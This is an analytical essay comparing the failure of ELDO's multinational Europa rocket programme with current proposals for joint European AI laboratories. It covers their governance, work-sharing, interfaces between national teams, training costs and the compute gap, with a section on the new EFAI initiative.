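The main question is whether a strong prime contractor could have made Europa work while governments still disagreed about why they wanted it. Supporters of the organisational explanation can point to the faulty wiring in Astris, which a competent central engineering team should have caught, and to Diamant's success under a single firm. They can also cite ESRO's good record, which it achieved with many of the same quarrelling members.

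The best evidence that the governments' conflicting aims caused the failure is how they behaved when they could have strengthened ELDO's central management. In 1966 they gave the Secretariat more power but limited its choice of contractors, and after the 1971 explosion they declined to pay for the reforms that Aubinière proposed. A prime contractor would have needed authority over every stage of the rocket, which would have required someone else to give up control.

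The two explanations are largely compatible because each better explains different events. Poor organisation better explains the 1971 explosion, and perhaps some of the earlier faults. Conflicting aims better explain why the organisation was so weak, why Britain left and why there was no fifth attempt. But they don't fully explain the weak organisation, because the Secretariat could have corrected some of its own management mistakes without a new treaty.

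They differ most on the remedy. If conflicting aims were the main cause, better management would not have saved Europa unless governments had first agreed on what they wanted. The 1973 settlement suggests that they didn't need to agree fully. France still cared most about a launcher, West Germany about working with the Americans on the shuttle, and Britain was still unenthusiastic about European rockets. Each paid mainly for the programmes it wanted, and the country that paid most for a programme led it.

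## What the case can teach joint AI projects

ELDO seems to be almost absent from debates about joint AI projects. Scholars who propose new international institutions for AI usually look to other bodies as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists CERN, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change among them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) cites CERN, Airbus, Intelsat, the fusion project ITER and the Human Genome Project. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson et al., 2025) also discusses failures, but recent ones such as Gaia-X and the battery maker Northvolt.

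A talk by Leopold Summerer, who heads ESA's Advanced Concepts and Studies Office, comes closest to applying ELDO's history to AI. Dargan reports in *Europe's Moonshot Ambitions for AI* that Summerer told an audience in Brussels that Europe could do "something very similar" for AI. Summerer traced ESA back to Amaldi's call for a "CERN for space" and said that two earlier organisations had merged to form it in 1975. Dargan does not mention that one of them, ELDO, never put a satellite into orbit.

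The wish for a CERN for space led to ESRO, which worked, and ELDO, which did not. We can predict little about a joint AI laboratory's success from a plan to copy CERN, because so much depends on how the founders divide the work and the authority. Any lesson from ELDO is an inference from its history, and supporters of a joint laboratory have not yet had to respond to it.

### Who would decide

Most of the proposals would give a joint laboratory's leaders more freedom than ELDO's Secretariat had. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a central institution with programme directors and autonomy for its researchers. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to oversee the project but leave its daily running to appointed leaders. Tan and colleagues want a company whose managers serve customers' needs rather than seek political favour.

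In 1966, ministers agreed to strengthen ELDO's central management, but at the same meeting they limited its choice of contractors. A promise of autonomy is therefore worth little unless it covers decisions that governments dislike, such as rejecting a member's work or giving that work to another country. Abecassis and colleagues do not spell out whether the leaders of their proposed project could make such decisions. Tan and colleagues leave the structure open, with options ranging from a full merger to a federation much closer to ELDO, in which member firms would keep substantial autonomy.

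Some supporters of a CERN for AI put their trust in a treaty. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, lists six reasons for CERN's success. The first is that a treaty created it as an intergovernmental organisation, which gave it legitimacy and stable finances. ELDO had a treaty too, but Britain refused any new financial commitments only four years after the treaty came into force. The treaty also made a bad arrangement harder to change, because it gave each government the right to place its own contracts.

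### Where the work would happen

CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the argument of two AI researchers, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, that spreading investment in computing across Europe is not enough, and that talent and infrastructure should be in a single centre with long-term public funding. Hoos is also one of the many co-authors of the Abecassis blueprint, which allows a few core sites, though fewer than there are member countries.

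A single site would remove many of the interfaces between national teams, but other interfaces would remain. The faulty wiring in Astris ran between two firms from the same country. Governments would also be harder to persuade, because most would be paying for jobs and expertise in another country. A few core sites would ease that problem, provided each could do a complete piece of work.

Tan and colleagues criticize OpenEuroLLM, an EU-supported consortium that develops open language models for European languages, and similar non-profit consortia. They argue that a competitor needs one product strategy, "not 20 separate research agendas" that share a fixed budget, and they would start with four laboratories instead of twenty. They object to the incentives and skills in these consortia more than to parts that do not fit together. They are also promoting a rival model, though they suggest OpenEuroLLM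 as a possible launch partner for it.

Governments could also fund several complete laboratories. Next Frontier AI, an initiative led by the German innovation agency SPRIND, plans three new ones in Europe. Europa needed all three of its stages to work, whereas this plan needs only one laboratory to succeed. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But the three laboratories would have to share the available money and computing power, which could lower each one's odds.

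### How members would share the work

Each ELDO member expected industrial work worth at least 80% of what it paid. Tan and colleagues oppose permanent national quotas, although they accept that governments will try to help their own companies. Intelsat's approach is a compromise, because it based contracts on members' investment only where price and quality were competitive. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed an "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project to build artificial general intelligence.

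Intelsat's rule is close to ESRO's practice of using national shares to choose between roughly equal bids. This kind of rule protects the quality of the work, but it doesn't guarantee that members will be satisfied. Spain and Denmark both threatened to leave ESRO under its version. The rule works best if members value the finished product more than the contracts.

Abecassis and colleagues would let members contribute money, computing power, data or talent, and could give each member access to the models in proportion to its contribution. Relying on a contribution is riskier the harder it is to replace. If one country's computing centre is late, the project can probably use another at extra expense. When Coralie failed, ELDO had no other second stage to use. An AI project would be similarly dependent on a country that supplied the only team for an essential step in training.

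Tan and colleagues also recommend clear milestones and a plan for closing the company if it does not deliver. ELDO would have benefited from such a plan. In 1966, one argument for keeping Europa was that cancelling it would probably cost as much as finishing it.

### Europe's new laboratory

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes it as a way to pool public computing power and private investment. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*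 puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI may already be late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes a similarly named project that France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If that project became EFAI, it launched at least eight months late.

Pooling computing time is a safer way to share the burden than giving each country a part of the model to build. The laboratory's purpose is less clear. Telecompaper describes an effort to work on frontier models, which are the most capable available or close to it, and to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents, instead stresses research on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.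 One laboratory could do both while money is plentiful, but if money runs short, governments that want a usable model soon may disagree with those that want long-term research.

The Centre for Future Generations similarly criticised the Commission's strategy for AI in science for trying to do too many things at once. In the press release *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel, the Centre's Advanced AI director, listed three options for Europe: give academics more computing power, fund risky projects through an innovation agency, or build a true frontier laboratory with its own staff. ELDO's founders never made a comparable choice about what Europa was for, and this hurt them when costs rose.

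### A model built in four countries

Tan and colleagues suggest that members of their company could come to specialise in different steps, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation. It is easy to see how this could recreate ELDO's problem. Suppose four countries build a language model together:

- Country A collects and cleans the text.
- Country B does the pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text.
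- Country C does the post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.
- Country D evaluates the result.

Each team could do its own job well and the model could still turn out badly.

| Where the work meets | What could go wrong | Why the teams might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | A removes most computer code as poor-quality text, but B is planning a model that can program | The text is clean and the training runs smoothly |
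| Pretraining and post-training | C's software splits words into different pieces from B's, so the model receives garbled input | Each team's software works on its own models |
| Post-training and evaluation | D uses a different prompt format from C, so the scores are too low | Both formats are reasonable |
| Data and evaluation | A's text contains the answers to D's tests, so the scores are too high | A does not know which tests D will use |

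A shared specification and a few joint tests would catch most of these faults. Others would be harder to fix because no team would have made a mistake. In one common form of post-training, the model tries each problem many times and the software reinforces the successful attempts. If the model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 1.6%, so C has almost nothing to reinforce.

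The best solution might be for B to train the model further on such problems. That would use B's computing time and delay its schedule, so B might prefer C to find another way. A central team with authority over both could compare the two options and choose one, while a body like ELDO's Secretariat could only ask B or C to make the change.

It could also be hard to tell whose work was at fault. If the finished model gave dangerous medical advice in Polish, the cause might be too little Polish text, a problem in pretraining, or safety training that C did only in English. Secrecy would make the cause harder to find. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI companies protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, and companies that joined a consortium might not want to reveal them to their partners. The German engineers who installed Marconi's guidance units in Astris had a similar problem.

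### How AI models differ from rockets

AI teams can test the whole system early and often, which is a big advantage over ELDO's engineers, who had only four flights of the complete Europa to learn from. All four countries could run copies of the same model on the same day, and a failed test would not destroy it. They could also take a small model through every step before paying for a large one. Tan and colleagues estimate that ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, with about 100,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. They put the cost of that computing at about $150,000 in 2025.

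Cheap tests would not catch every problem, because some appear only in large models. A serious error in the data might also force the team to repeat the most expensive part of the training. Abecassis and colleagues projected in November 2025 that the leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, but warned that the method behind these figures was not very reliable.

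Failure would also be less obvious in a joint AI project than it was with Europa. A satellite either reaches orbit or does not, but a consortium can release a mediocre model and call it a success. Tan and colleagues complain that public laboratories have already produced many models that people do not use. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a project that missed the frontier could still leave behind trained researchers, good data and computing centres. But governments could keep paying for a weak project for longer, since no explosion would force them to review it.

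Delays would do more harm in AI than they did in rocketry. Tan and colleagues contrast the aerospace industry of the 1960s, where products took decades, with AI companies that release new models every few months. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a two-year delay, modest by ELDO's standards, would make it almost six times as expensive to match the leader. Britain complained in 1966 that Europa would be obsolete by the time it flew, and an AI laboratory that needed every government's consent could face the same problem much sooner.

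Governments would also find it harder to create demand for a joint AI model than they would have for Europa. Tan and colleagues point out that AI has a far wider range of users than launchers do, including businesses and hundreds of millions of individuals. They also recommend that public services promise to use a joint model, but that would guarantee only part of the market. Many other users could turn to American models or to open ones that anyone can download, much as European governments could turn to American launchers.

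### Whether good organisation would be enough

A sceptic could accept all of this advice and still expect a joint laboratory to fall short because it would have too little computing power. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together. On this view, ELDO is the wrong warning because its members had engineers who could build a rocket of the right size, as France showed with Ariane, whereas a well-run AI laboratory might still be too small.

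EFAI's early figures support the sceptic. Le Fil IA reports that EFAI would have 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If these are comparable to H100s, that is about 1% of what the United States had in October 2025. At $1.50 an hour, the price implied by Tan and colleagues' estimate, the computing would be worth about $150 million a year. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a single leading training run in 2027 would cost $2.8 billion. The comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for better management alone to close.

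Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership would not have to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier for much less money, and argue that new methods may matter more than further growth in scale. But both are single companies, so they are weak evidence about whether several governments could do the same, and Abecassis and colleagues themselves place the two companies' models below the frontier.

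The blueprint also relies on Europe building five "gigafactories" by 2027. These are large AI computing centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each, and one would have almost nine times EFAI's reported computing power. But the EU opened its call for them only in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), so 2027 now looks optimistic. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, is more ambitious still. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year …* that its goal is for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. The EU had about 5% in 2025.

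Talent is a more hopeful part of the reply. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. They also think Meta has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite having plenty of computing power. However, the 87 include people who left for American laboratories years ago, so a partnership could try to recruit all of them but might get fewer. Good researchers would also want enough chips, and leaders who could make decisions without months of negotiation.

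A partnership might do better with a goal other than building the most capable model. Abecassis and colleagues suggest reliable AI for sensitive uses, such as government services, where buyers may care more about control and trust than about top test scores. This would need less computing power, and governments could be the first customers. But members would have to agree on that goal before dividing the work, and accept that the laboratory might never match the leading American ones.
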